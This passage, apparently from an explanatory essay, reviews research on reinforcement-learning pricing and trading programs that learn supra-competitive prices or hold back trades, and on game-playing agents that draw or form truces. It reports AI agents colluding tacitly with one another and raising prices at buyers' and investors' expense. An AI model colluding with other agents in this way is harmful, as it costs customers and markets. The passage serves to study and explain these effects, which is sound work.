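Asker and colleagues also gave pairs of chosen-price learners a memory of the last period's prices, using a coarser list of 25 prices. The median price was 8.75 with no weight on the future and 10, the monopoly price, with a discount factor of 0.95. Most of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices therefore appeared even when the programs put no weight on the future, so the threat of punishment could not have affected them. The patient programs weren't necessarily failing to learn too, because such a threat may have kept them at prices that the others reached by failing to learn. Patience also raised prices among the programs that updated their estimates for every price, to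 a median of 6.25. Those programs correctly calculate today's profit from a price cut, but they can still be wrong about what would follow, because they rarely encounter the situations a cut leads to.

### Optimistic starts and random exploration

The 2020 pricing programs explored by choosing prices at random, and they priced almost competitively when they had no memory. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues tested whether the method of exploration explained the difference. They ran two sets of programs in the example market, with a cost of 1, buyers who pay up to 2, and 15 prices. One set started with estimates that were all too high and never chose prices at random. The other started with neutral estimates and explored at random less and less over time, as the 2020 programs had. Each setting had 1,000 runs.

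Without memory, the random explorers learned to compete. They almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest price above cost, and never ended more than one step above it. With 100 prices to choose from, their prices fell almost to cost. The optimistic programs settled on much higher prices. Calvano and colleagues also mixed the two methods, and the more random exploration they added, the closer prices came to cost.

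Calvano and colleagues then gave the programs a one-period memory, which makes punishment possible. In this market, undercutting the monopoly price roughly doubles a seller's profit for one period, and a price war then reduces it to almost nothing. Grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least about 1/2. The optimistic programs charged high prices even with a discount factor close to zero. The random explorers priced competitively at low discount factors and raised their prices only as the discount factor rose, eventually earning more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit.

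Forced price cuts led to the same conclusion. Random explorers that had settled on high prices punished the cut, but optimistic programs with no memory, or with a discount factor near zero, did not.

Collusion cannot be an equilibrium for impatient or forgetful programs, so if they charge high prices, we can tell that learning has failed without examining their strategies. But optimistic starting values are not always a sign of failure, because they can lead to genuine collusion when it is feasible, as Bertrand and colleagues proved.

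Optimistic starts are risky here because they concentrate exploration in the early periods, when the rival is also trying everything, and then end it for good. Calvano and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning warns against the method in environments that keep changing, and a rival that is still learning creates such an environment. Calvano and colleagues also suggest a related explanation for the puzzle in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 study, where Q-learners without memory held back output. Those programs explored at random but probably stopped too soon.

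The two groups disagree about how much of the problem random exploration solves. When Asker and colleagues added it to their memoryless programs, the median price fell from 8.03 with the least exploration to 4.15 with the most, still about twice the competitive price. However, their programs still started with optimistic estimates and had a learning rate of 0.1, so each try corrected only a tenth of the error in an estimate. In the setting with the most exploration, the programs tried every price at least 48 times, then stopped exploring abruptly while they were still choosing at random 40 percent of the time. The memoryless programs of Calvano and colleagues had a learning rate of 0.3, tried each price at random well over 150 times on average, and stopped exploring gradually. Calvano and colleagues also found that lower starting estimates lead to lower prices with the same amount of random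 exploration, so the starting estimates explain at least part of the disagreement.

### Traders that hold back

Insufficient exploration can also make agents hold back in financial markets, where they choose how much to buy or sell. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two Q-learning programs that are given an asset's true value before they trade it. If the asset is worth more than its price, a program can profit by buying, but its order raises the price and reduces the profit for both. Small orders are like high prices between sellers, because the programs would earn the most if both placed small orders, but each could gain by placing a larger one.

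The programs share the market with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and with investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders and sets the price. Neither program sees the other's orders, but each remembers the last period's price and the asset's value.

When there was little noise, the profit gain was about 75 percent. It fell as Dou and colleagues added noise, then rose again when there was a great deal of it. The programs competed less aggressively at both ends of this U-shaped curve, but for different reasons.

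When there is little noise, the price reveals what the other program did. If it moves further than two small orders would have moved it, one of the programs has probably placed a large order. The programs learned a price-trigger strategy, in which they place small orders after a moderate price and large ones after an extreme price. During random exploration, large orders earn more on average, so both programs begin by placing them. This leads to extreme prices and poor profits, which lower the programs' estimates of what they will earn after an extreme price. A large order after a moderate price leads to an extreme price, so its estimated value falls too, until a small order has the higher estimate. After an extreme price, the programs still prefer large orders, and these become the punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence."

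With a lot of noise, a program can infer little about the other program from the price, and profits depend mostly on luck. Suppose a small order reliably earns 1, while a large one earns either 6.2 or −3.8 with equal probability, an average of 1.2. A program with α = 0.1 starts with the correct estimates. If its next large order earns 6.2, the estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.7. The program keeps placing large orders, and further results correct the error. If the order loses 3.8, the estimate drops to 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−3.8) = 0.7. The small order now looks better, so the program stops placing large ones and the error remains.

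Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Larger orders have more variable results, so the program is more likely to discard them and ends up behaving as if it disliked risk, though nobody gave it that preference. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and the result "artificial stupidity." It also occurs when there is little noise, if few investors ignore news. The market maker then infers so much from every order that informed traders have to trade very cautiously, and random orders dominate the price again.

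Dou and colleagues told the mechanisms apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Little noise | A lot of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Force one program to place a larger order for one period | Both place larger orders in the next period and earn less | The other program does not react |
| Add more noise | Profit gain falls | Profit gain rises |
| Make the programs more patient | Profit gain rises | Almost no effect |
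| Raise the learning rate α | Effect depends on how fast exploration fades | Profit gain rises |

Dou and colleagues also shifted the price with unexpected random orders. In the market with little noise, the programs ignored a small shift but reacted about equally strongly to all the larger ones, as a strategy with a threshold would. When they removed the last price from the programs' memory in this market, the profit gain fell to zero. These results make a strong case for learned cooperation, because drifting estimates would not explain why the extra profit depends on both patience and seeing the last price.

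In the noisy market, when Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order, it earned more and the other program didn't retaliate. It could have earned that extra profit all along, so this is spurious collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. Dou and colleagues still call it collusion because their definition requires only that the traders earn more than they would in competition, and that each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word, asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Harrington's definition doesn't require an agreement, so it covers the programs with price-trigger strategies, but Brown's objection is stronger for the noisy market, where neither program responds to the other.

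Both mechanisms harm the market in the same way. News about an asset's value gets into its price through informed orders, so when the programs hold back, the price carries less information and stays further from the true value. The market maker also has to absorb more of each random order, which makes the market less liquid. The mechanisms differ partly in who loses money. With little noise, each program earned about 54 on average, nearly all from the investors who ignore news. With a lot of noise, the programs earned about the same, but roughly a fifth came from the noise traders.

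The owners of such programs could reduce over-pruning by lowering the learning rate, which averages over more results. In the noisy market, a trader gains by lowering its own rate while the other keeps a high one, but if both lower their rates far enough, they compete and both earn less. When Dou and colleagues let the programs learn their own learning rates, the programs could settle on high ones. The rates were also chosen by a Q-learner, so that choice may have been subject to the same bias.

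### Learners that give up losing prices

Calvano and colleagues suggested that methods which learn a pricing rule directly might avoid spurious collusion. But Frick's programs trained with proximal policy optimisation, one such method, charged high prices unconditionally. A proof gives stronger reason for confidence in another group of algorithms.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) sets a modest requirement for a program to be domination-avoiding. In the long run, the program must almost never charge an empirically dominated price. A price is empirically dominated if another price would have earned strictly more, given what the rival actually charged, in all but a tiny fraction of past periods. The sellers stuck at 1.80 violate this requirement because, after enough periods at that price, 1.73 would have earned more almost every time.

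Nisan and Zerah prove that when all the players in a finite game are of this kind, they eventually almost never use any action that repeated elimination would remove. Repeated elimination deletes every action that some other action always beats, then does the same in the smaller game that remains. In the logit market of 2020, prices ran up to 1.97. Against any rival price in that range, 1.68 earns more than anything higher, so the programs learn to drop the prices above it. Once neither charges more than 1.68, about 1.56 beats everything above it, and then about 1.51. This continues down towards the static Nash price of 1.47, and a similar process removes prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah show that only prices within two grid steps of the Nash price can survive, so the ceiling here is about 1.55, far below the monopoly price of 1.92.

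Many standard algorithms qualify, including fictitious play, which chooses the best reply to the rival's past prices, and multiplicative weights, which chooses at random but favours prices that would have earned more so far. A version of EXP3 also qualifies, although it learns only from the prices it charges. A program that updates only the chosen action therefore need not get stuck at high prices, provided that it keeps exploring and uses the results well.

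Programs that minimise external regret can still charge high prices. A program's external regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price throughout. Suppose buyers never walk away and two programs always charge the same price as each other. That price is usually high and very occasionally many times higher, and the rare periods at the extreme price bring in half the profit. Any single fixed price would lose either those windfalls or most of the sales at the usual price, so neither program has any external regret. Nisan and Zerah prove that prices can be arbitrarily high under this condition. Internal regret is a stricter measure. It is the extra profit a program would have made by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Replacing the extreme price with a lower one would have raised profit, so programs that minimise internal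 regret cannot keep up this pattern. Nisan and Zerah prove that all such programs are domination-avoiding.

The Q-learners of 2020 fall outside the class because they plan ahead. Memory alone would not exclude them, since a program can run a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of finitely many situations and still qualify. But a patient Q-learner can turn down a price cut that would raise its profit now if the cut would lead to a price war later, and a domination-avoiding program cannot keep doing that. The proof therefore rules out both spurious and genuine collusion, but it does not cover programs that plan ahead.

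The pricing result applies to two sellers with the same costs and equally good products, logit demand, and a finite list of prices that includes some above and some below the Nash price. It describes the long run and gives no bound on how long this takes, though multiplicative weights reached the competitive price within a million periods in Nisan and Zerah's simulations of the 2020 market. The result also requires both sellers to use a program of this kind. Nisan and Zerah cite earlier work in which high prices arose when only one seller was minimising regret.

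## High prices from learners whose estimates move together

A program that has stopped exploring can keep a high price because it never learns that a cut would raise its profit. Programs that keep exploring learn this and cut their prices, but each earns less when its rival soon cuts too. Both then return to the high price, although neither keeps a record of what the other did. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the cause spontaneous coupling. Two programs that learn from the same run of play form estimates that rise and fall together, and this can keep them cooperating without any threat.

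Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob have two dollars each, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally, whoever paid in. Paying in counts as cooperating and keeping the money as defecting. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
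| Alice defects | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 0.2 more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Alice and Bob each leave the choice to a Q-learning program with no memory. The program takes the action with the higher estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the two at random, so it takes the less favoured action with probability ε/2, and ε stays constant over time. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated such programs with ε = 0.1. The programs learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of defection.

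### Why defection doesn't last

A program updates only the estimate for the action it takes, so it learns faster about the action it prefers. In one period, the estimate for an action a changes on average by

α × (probability of taking a) × [average payoff from a + δ × (higher of the two estimates) − Q(a)].

Banchio and Mantegazza study the limit in which updates are small and very frequent. The randomness then averages out, and this expression gives the speed at which the estimate moves. Suppose that both programs start with the same estimates. While both prefer to cooperate (C), the estimates move at

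dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2) · 2g + (ε/2) · g + δQ(C) − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2) · (2 + g) + (ε/2) · 2 + δQ(C) − Q(D)].

While both prefer to defect (D), they move at

dQ(C)/dt = α(ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2) · g + (ε/2) · 2g + δQ(D) − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2) · 2 + (ε/2) · (2 + g) + δQ(D) − Q(D)].

The factor in front of each bracket is what matters. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.95α for the preferred action and 0.05α for the other, so a program learns 19 times as fast about the action it prefers. If g = 1.8 and the programs ignore the future (δ = 0), the equations reduce to this:

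| | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer to cooperate | Moves towards 3.51 at speed 0.95α | Moves towards 3.71 at speed 0.05α |
| Both prefer to defect | Moves towards 1.89 at speed 0.05α | Moves towards 2.09 at speed 0.95α |

In both rows, defecting has the higher target, so a program that stayed in either row long enough would learn to defect. But the programs switch too early for that. Suppose all the estimates are about 3.5 and both programs have just started to defect. The estimate for defecting falls by about 1.34α per period, while the one for cooperating falls by only 0.08α, because the programs rarely cooperate. The estimate for cooperating is soon the higher one, so both programs go back to cooperating. Because they switch back at about the same time, neither learns how low the payoff is for cooperating with a defector.

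The next spell of defection begins when one program learns from its occasional experiments that defecting earns slightly more than cooperating. If Alice's program starts to defect, Bob's earns 1.8 from cooperating instead of 3.6, so its estimate for cooperating drops quickly and it defects too.

### The limit on exploration

In the averaged system, these cycles shrink to a single point. Where the two estimates are equal, mutual cooperation pushes the estimate for defecting above the other, and mutual defection pushes it back below. The system therefore cannot leave the boundary between cooperating and defecting. It slides along it until the pushes balance, at

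Q(C) = Q(D) = [1 + g + √((g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2))] / (1 − δ).

In the example, this is 3.51, and the programs prefer to cooperate about 99 percent of the time. The expression under the square root is positive only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Cooperation can therefore last only if the programs explore less than this. The limit is 18 percent for g = 1.2, 42 percent for g = 1.5 and 67 percent for g = 1.8, far more than programs of this kind normally explore. Banchio and Mantegazza discuss the cooperative steady state and the end of the sliding motion separately, but they are the same point and have the same condition. (Two sentences in the paper print the inequality the wrong way round, which contradicts its own proposition and proof.)

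Another steady state, in which both programs prefer to defect, exists at every level of exploration. All pairs with equal starting estimates end up there when exploration is at or above the limit, but below it the outcome depends on what those estimates are. If the two programs' starting estimates differ, the averaged system can become chaotic, but it still stays near the point where cooperating and defecting look equally good.

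Exploration matters here only because it sets how fast the programs learn about each action. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program that learns equally fast about all its actions will find a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. This explains why Asker and colleagues' programs competed once they updated their estimates for every price.

### Whether coupling is collusion

Banchio and Mantegazza argue that this counts as collusion because an observer could not tell the outcome from ordinary collusion. A cartel may also alternate between high prices and price wars when its members cannot see each other's prices clearly. Coupling can also reproduce market division, in which competitors agree to stay out of each other's territory. In one simulation, two advertisers bid for three search keywords, one linked to each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Bidding on all three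 is the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand, which raised the expected payoff per round from 0.3 to 0.6 for both.

However, coupling does not deter either program from deviating. If we froze Bob's program while its estimates favor cooperation, Alice's could defect in every period and earn 0.2 more each time. Bob's program has no memory, so it could not respond. Their cooperation is a learning failure under the best-response test and is not collusion by Harrington's definition.

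The reply is less convincing if Bob's program is still learning. If Alice replaces her program with one that always defects, Bob's program will soon learn to defect too, and Alice's average payoff will fall from about 3.5 to 2.09. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, calls this a "reactive commitment" to cooperation. An owner may therefore have a reason not to exploit such a program permanently, even though the program never learned to punish defection.

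Conjeaud also asks how much exploration the owners would choose for their programs. An owner can secure more than the competitive payoff by switching exploration off, whatever the rival does. If the rival explores, the owner's program settles on the competitive action and gains whenever the rival happens to cooperate. If neither explores, both earn more than the competitive payoff. Both owners must therefore earn more than that payoff in any equilibrium. In simulations, the owners still tended to choose more exploration than was best for them jointly. The program that explores more discovers sooner that defecting earns more, and can exploit the other until the other learns this too.

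### Experiments that coincide

In spontaneous coupling, each program experiments independently, but high prices can also arise because the programs' experiments coincide. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers whose algorithms ignore their rivals. The algorithms use the upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus to the estimate for any rarely tried price and then picks the price with the highest total. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the high prices in that work to coordinated experiments.

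In the market with two prices, if two sellers always try the same price at the same time, each records a profit of 3 for the high price and 1 for the low price. Neither sees the 5 it would earn by undercutting the other, so the high price looks better to both. Their estimates are accurate only when both change price together.

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that programs with no memory reach high prices largely because they experiment at the same time. One program can break up any shared high price by cutting its own, but when both charge the competitive price, a program that raises its price alone only earns less. According to Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Lambin also studied an established firm that stops experimenting before a new competitor arrives. Only the newcomer then experiments, and prices fall to the competitive level.

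If programs return to high prices by moving together, making them move at different times should stop it. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested this in a logit market with 20 prices. Each program changed its price at random moments, and the researchers varied how often the two did so simultaneously. Programs with no memory earned well above the competitive profit when they always moved together and about the competitive profit when they never did. (Very high exploration also raised profits, but only because the programs often picked high prices at random.)

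In a market with only two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues had the programs move at the same time for 100,000 updates, then at different times. The cycles stopped, and the programs charged the low price most of the time. When one program tried to return to the high price, its rival was still charging the low one, so the attempt went badly.

Programs with a memory were less sensitive to timing if they could see their rival's current price. They learned to punish price cuts even when they never changed prices at the same time, which fits Klein's earlier result that programs can collude while taking turns. Programs that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update rarely learned to punish cuts unless they usually changed prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that collusion without memory is unlikely in most retail markets, where sellers change prices at different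 times, though repeated auctions make bidders act at the same time.

### Sure to collapse, but slowly

Xu and Zhao prove that the high prices of memoryless Q-learners cannot last if the programs keep exploring. Their result covers the prisoner's dilemma and markets in which the cheaper seller takes all the customers. Asker and colleagues showed that, without exploration, such programs can get stuck at any shared price. If the programs keep a small, constant chance of exploring, a series of experiments by one program at a time can take them from any such price down to the competitive one. To leave it, both must experiment in the same period. If each experiments once in 1,000 periods, that happens only once in a million periods. As exploration becomes rarer, the share of time spent at high prices therefore shrinks to zero.

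The programs overvalue very low prices, so prices don't fall through a simple series of cuts. Suppose δ = 0.9 and both programs charge a price that earns 0.5 per period, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. One of them experiments with a very low price and earns 0.1. The target for its estimate of the low price's value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, because the formula values later periods as if the program returned to the better price. A value of 4.6 is reasonable for a single experiment, but charging the low price forever is worth only 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

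Later, when undercutting has reduced its other estimates, the program may switch to the very low price, earn less than it estimated, and move to a higher price. Its rival has been selling nothing and is also changing its price, so both prices can jump back up. Each of these rounds lowers some of the inflated estimates, because a program abandons a price only after its estimate for that price has fallen. But further experiments with low prices inflate them again.

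Xu and Zhao approximate this process as a random walk towards the competitive state, in which each experiment can move the programs one step closer or one step back. Suppose the programs start 50 steps away. If an experiment moves them closer 30 percent of the time and back 20 percent of the time, they will need about 480 experiments on average. If the percentages are reversed, they will need about 19 billion. A high discount factor, which makes programs patient, lengthens the walk and makes steps back more likely, so patient programs can keep prices high for longer than any simulation can run. When Xu and Zhao prevented just one program from experimenting with unprofitable prices, the pair reached the competitive price in a manageable time.

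These results qualify the theory of spontaneous coupling. In Banchio and Mantegazza's averaged system, less exploration should increase cooperation. But when Xu and Zhao cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 in simulations of the same prisoner's dilemma, cooperation became less common for values of g up to 1.6. They attribute the discrepancy to the averaging, which keeps two programs' estimates equal forever if they start equal. Real updates depend on what each program happens to earn, so the estimates drift apart, and once the programs fall into mutual defection they rarely escape. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) similarly argues that a theory without randomness cannot explain the random cycles in simulations. The two proofs are nevertheless compatible, because Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and let the learning rate shrink to zero, while Xu and Zhao do the reverse.

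### Keeping or changing partners

Learners' estimates become coupled only if the learners keep meeting. In September 2026, Arslan, Kim and Xiao ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, to test whether keeping the same partner raises prices. Four agents traded in pairs in the logit market of 2020, with 33 possible prices. A Q-learning table set each agent's price, and a small language model attached to it could not override the table's highest-valued price.

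Arslan and colleagues kept the same pairs of agents together in half of the runs and reshuffled the pairs at random, every 50 rounds on average, in the other half. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's past prices and whether agents could send messages, though the messages turned out to carry no useful information. Each of the eight conditions had five runs of 8,000 rounds. Before the first run, the researchers registered their hypotheses and methods, and set 0.10 as the smallest difference in profit gain worth detecting.

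The main registered result was clear. Averaged over training, the profit gain was 0.27 higher with a fixed partner, with a 95 percent interval of 0.20 to 0.35, and the difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. A registered test of whether fixed partners also learned to punish more was inconclusive, after a correction for ordinary best responses. Arslan and colleagues chose the other comparisons in this table after seeing data:

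| Fixed partner minus reshuffled partners | Status | Difference in profit gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions, averaged over training | Registered | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Rival's prices hidden, averaged over training | Post hoc | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Rival's prices hidden, end of training | Post hoc | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Rival's prices visible, end of training | Post hoc | 0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 |

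The runs with hidden prices are the most informative about coupling, because an agent that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. Punishment therefore cannot explain why the average profit gain was 0.53 with a fixed partner and 0.23 with reshuffled ones. Average prices settled at 1.66 and 1.58, respectively. All the agents had started at a profit gain of 0.39, so profits rose with fixed partners and fell with reshuffled ones. In 80 percent of the tests on fixed pairs, an agent could have gained immediately from a price cut, and its rival would not have responded. Most of these high prices were therefore spurious collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition.

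When prices were visible, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero by the end of training, so much of it seems to have come from fixed pairs learning faster. Comparing hidden and visible prices does not perfectly isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices, because hiding them also reduces the number of separate situations in the table.

Arslan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain Q-learner and found a positive effect in all 25 further sets of runs. In five longer sets of a million rounds with hidden prices, fixed pairs kept a profit gain of 0.68, while reshuffled agents ended slightly below the competitive level. The fixed pairs did not collapse, but exploration faded out in these runs, whereas Xu and Zhao's proof requires it to continue.

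Arslan and colleagues chose coupling as a possible explanation after reading four of the five sets of results. They then wrote down 15 predictions about the mechanism before running the relevant tests or analyses. They class all of these tests and analyses as exploratory. Seven predictions had the right direction, one was partly right, four failed and three could not be scored. By a stricter standard based on confidence intervals, only one prediction held in the original five sets.

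As predicted, the effect of reshuffling disappeared with only two agents, since reshuffling cannot change anyone's partner. It also nearly disappeared when the programs updated their estimates for every price, but those programs should have priced near the competitive level and did not. In an unplanned variant, agents with about three permanent partners each earned little more than agents whose partners kept changing, which suggests that having a single partner matters more than having a lasting one.

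A simpler explanation also fits these tests. An agent that meets several rivals may just be responding to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than that of one cooperative partner. To separate the two explanations, Arslan and colleagues checked whether partners' value tables became more alike than those of agents that had not traded together. They did, most strongly when prices were hidden. But in the further runs with hidden prices, the similarity measure was 0.036 for partners and 0.017 for agents that had never met, which should have scored about zero, so about half of the apparent coupling did not come from being partners.

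## Stalemates and truces in games

Two sellers that keep their prices high can both earn more at their customers' expense. In chess, whatever one player gains, the other loses, so two players cannot both profit from going easy on each other, however long they have trained together. The same reasoning rules out mutually profitable cooperation in many of the cases where game-playing agents seem to have stopped competing.

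### Why a truce cannot benefit both players

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero, as when a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. One player can do better only if the other does worse, so no outcome is better for both players than another.

Playing the game repeatedly doesn't change this. Grim trigger can hold prices up because a price war hurts both sellers, so neither wants to start one. In a zero-sum game, a punishment that takes a point from A gives it to B. B therefore has no reason to wait until A misbehaves, and A has no reason to hold back to avoid a punishment that B would impose anyway.

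John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a benchmark for judging draws. Every finite zero-sum game between two agents, A and B, has a value, v, such that A can secure an average of at least v whatever B does, and B can secure at least −v whatever A does. If v is 0, two agents that always draw are each getting what they could guarantee. If v is 0.4, A is giving up 0.4 a game by drawing. Even when v is 0, an agent that draws against an opponent it could beat is not playing its best response.

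When two agents stop fighting in what looks like a zero-sum game, either a draw is correct play, at least one agent has failed to learn, or the reward in the code is not zero-sum. The reward is easy to check by adding up what the two agents receive. If a programmer deducts 0.1 from both agents for every fight, two equally strong agents each expect −0.1 from fighting and 0 from leaving each other alone, so a truce benefits both.

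The argument covers two players, or two teams, each with a shared reward. With three players, two can leave each other alone and gain at the expense of the third, so the argument alone can't rule out a truce among the 16 bots in the Quake III story.

### Chess players that draw

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence from self-play. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns a board game from its rules by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. The researchers trained it separately on ordinary chess and on nine versions with slightly different rules. For each version, it then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

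With more time to think, AlphaZero drew a larger share of its games under all ten sets of rules. The extra time seems to have prevented the mistakes that lose games. If the draws had come from missed chances, more time should have turned some of them into wins. In ordinary chess, White's average score, counting a draw as half a point, also fell from 51.8 percent to 50.8 percent, so the advantage of moving first shrank as play improved.

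The rule changes are a second reason to attribute the draws to the game. AlphaZero drew less often when pawns could advance two squares from anywhere on the board, when castling was illegal, and when leaving the opponent without a legal move counted as a win instead of a draw. It drew more often when pawns could step backwards to defend weak squares. The learning method and its settings were the same throughout. A general tendency to avoid conflict would not explain why draws became rarer when the rules removed ways of defending.

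This isn't a proof, because the same network plays both sides, and both could overlook the same winning plan no matter how much thinking time they get. But cooperation isn't needed to explain these results.

### Agents that fail to press an attack

Pommerman is a research version of the video game Bomberman. Players move around a small grid and lay bombs, which explode after a short delay and kill anyone in range, including the player who laid them. A beginner that lays bombs at random mostly kills itself. Researchers have found that agents trained from scratch may stop laying bombs altogether, although bombs are the only weapon.

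An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a beginner's bomb kills the beginner 60 percent of the time and the opponent 10 percent of the time. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, laying a bomb is worth 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, while doing nothing is worth 0. The agent learns to do nothing, which is right for a player with its skills. Now suppose it gets better at running from explosions, so that a bomb would kill it 5 percent of the time and the opponent 15 percent of the time. Laying one is now worth 0.1, but the agent's estimate is still close to −0.5, so it keeps doing nothing, like the seller that never retried a price of 1.73.

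Much stronger players can also miss a win. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained an agent called DeepNash entirely by self-play. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on Gravon, the largest website for the game, and reached third place in the rankings.

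DeepNash tended to move a piece back and forth between two squares, threatening a weaker enemy piece each time. The opponent kept retreating, and DeepNash drew some of these games when it could have won. Under the rules used in training, a game is a draw after 200 consecutive moves without an attack, or after 2,000 moves in total. These draws were not truces, because DeepNash kept making threats and its opponents were people it had never trained with.

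Perolat and colleagues dealt with the habit without retraining the network. They limited how often DeepNash could repeat a threat, and they changed one of the network's inputs. This input, r, runs from 0 just after an attack to 1 when the game becomes a draw for lack of attacks. They replaced it with

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)².

Replacing r with r′ was meant to make DeepNash hurry. After 100 quiet moves, r is 0.5 and r′ is 0.75, so the network receives the number that would normally mean 150 quiet moves.

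These draws fail the best-response test, but they need not mean that DeepNash was far from a Nash equilibrium, which was what its training aimed for. An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the strongest possible opponent, but it does not have to exploit mistakes that such an opponent would never make. A player can therefore waste a winning position that came about only through a blunder and still be playing an equilibrium strategy, although it could have done better against the person who blundered.

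Holding back can also be a way to win, so an agent that rarely attacks is not necessarily peaceful. DeepNash's network gave every legal move at least a tiny probability, including terrible ones. Perolat and colleagues point out that an opponent could exploit this by keeping its pieces safe and making neutral moves until DeepNash blundered. If the chance of a blunder were 0.1 percent per move, DeepNash would have a 63 percent chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. To prevent this, the researchers removed moves with a probability below 3 percent.

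### Pong with a different reward

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on it with separate deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the values a Q-learning table would hold. The player that missed the ball always lost 1 point. The researchers varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from 1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which penalises both players equally for a lost ball. After training, they measured how many times the paddles hit the ball per point, and how long the player that had just scored took to serve again:

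| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Sum of both rewards per point | Paddle hits per point | Frames before the serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.15 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.93 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 4.49 | 276 |
| 0 | −1 | 4.31 | 408 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 6.20 | 433 |
| −0.75 | −1.75 | 409.50 | 592 |
| −1 | −2 | 654.66 | 393 |

With ρ = −1, the average rally was about 90 times as long as in the competitive game. In the longest rallies, both agents moved their paddles to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across. This position is safe because a random move can shift the paddle in only one direction. The averages vary widely (the standard deviation at ρ = −1 is 543 hits) because only some rallies reached this pattern. Such a rally can continue without any threat, since a player that lets the ball past loses a point itself.

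Long rallies alone would be weak evidence of cooperation. The competitive agents' rallies also got longer during training, because both agents learned to return the ball. The time an agent takes to serve is more informative. An agent that never chooses to serve still serves by accident after a little over 400 frames, because it occasionally acts at random. The agents with ρ at 0 or below took about that long or longer, so they had learned not to restart a game in which they could only lose points.

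A change in reward can make a truce worthwhile without producing one. With ρ = 0.5, two equally good players each lose an average of 0.25 per point and would be better off if nobody served. The agents still served quickly, which looks like a mistake by their own objective unless the server wins more than two thirds of the points. Tampuu and colleagues found that their competitive agents were too optimistic, expecting future rewards of about 0.5 in most situations when a realistic figure was about 0. They suggest that agents with more accurate estimates might start cooperating at higher values of ρ, so a learning failure may have kept these agents competing.

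### A survival game in which killing almost stopped

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) comes closer to the Quake III story. Agents move around a walled room, pick up items that restore health, and can strike one another with a short-range weapon. As in "battle royale" video games, they lose health outside a circular safe zone, which shrinks until it disappears. Fanti trained pairs of agents that shared one set of network weights, for 10 million steps on each of four variants. The training used proximal policy optimisation, the method that produced unconditional high prices in Frick's market.

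| Variant | Reward | The episode ends when | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low competitiveness | 1 per step alive | Both are dead | Usually attacked an opponent in range; most kills of the four |
| 2. Medium | 1 per step alive, −1 when dead | One is left | Almost stopped attacking opponents in range; kills nearly vanished |
| 3. Medium, with boxes to break | As in variant 2 | One is left | Attacked only when a box was in range; kills close to 0 |
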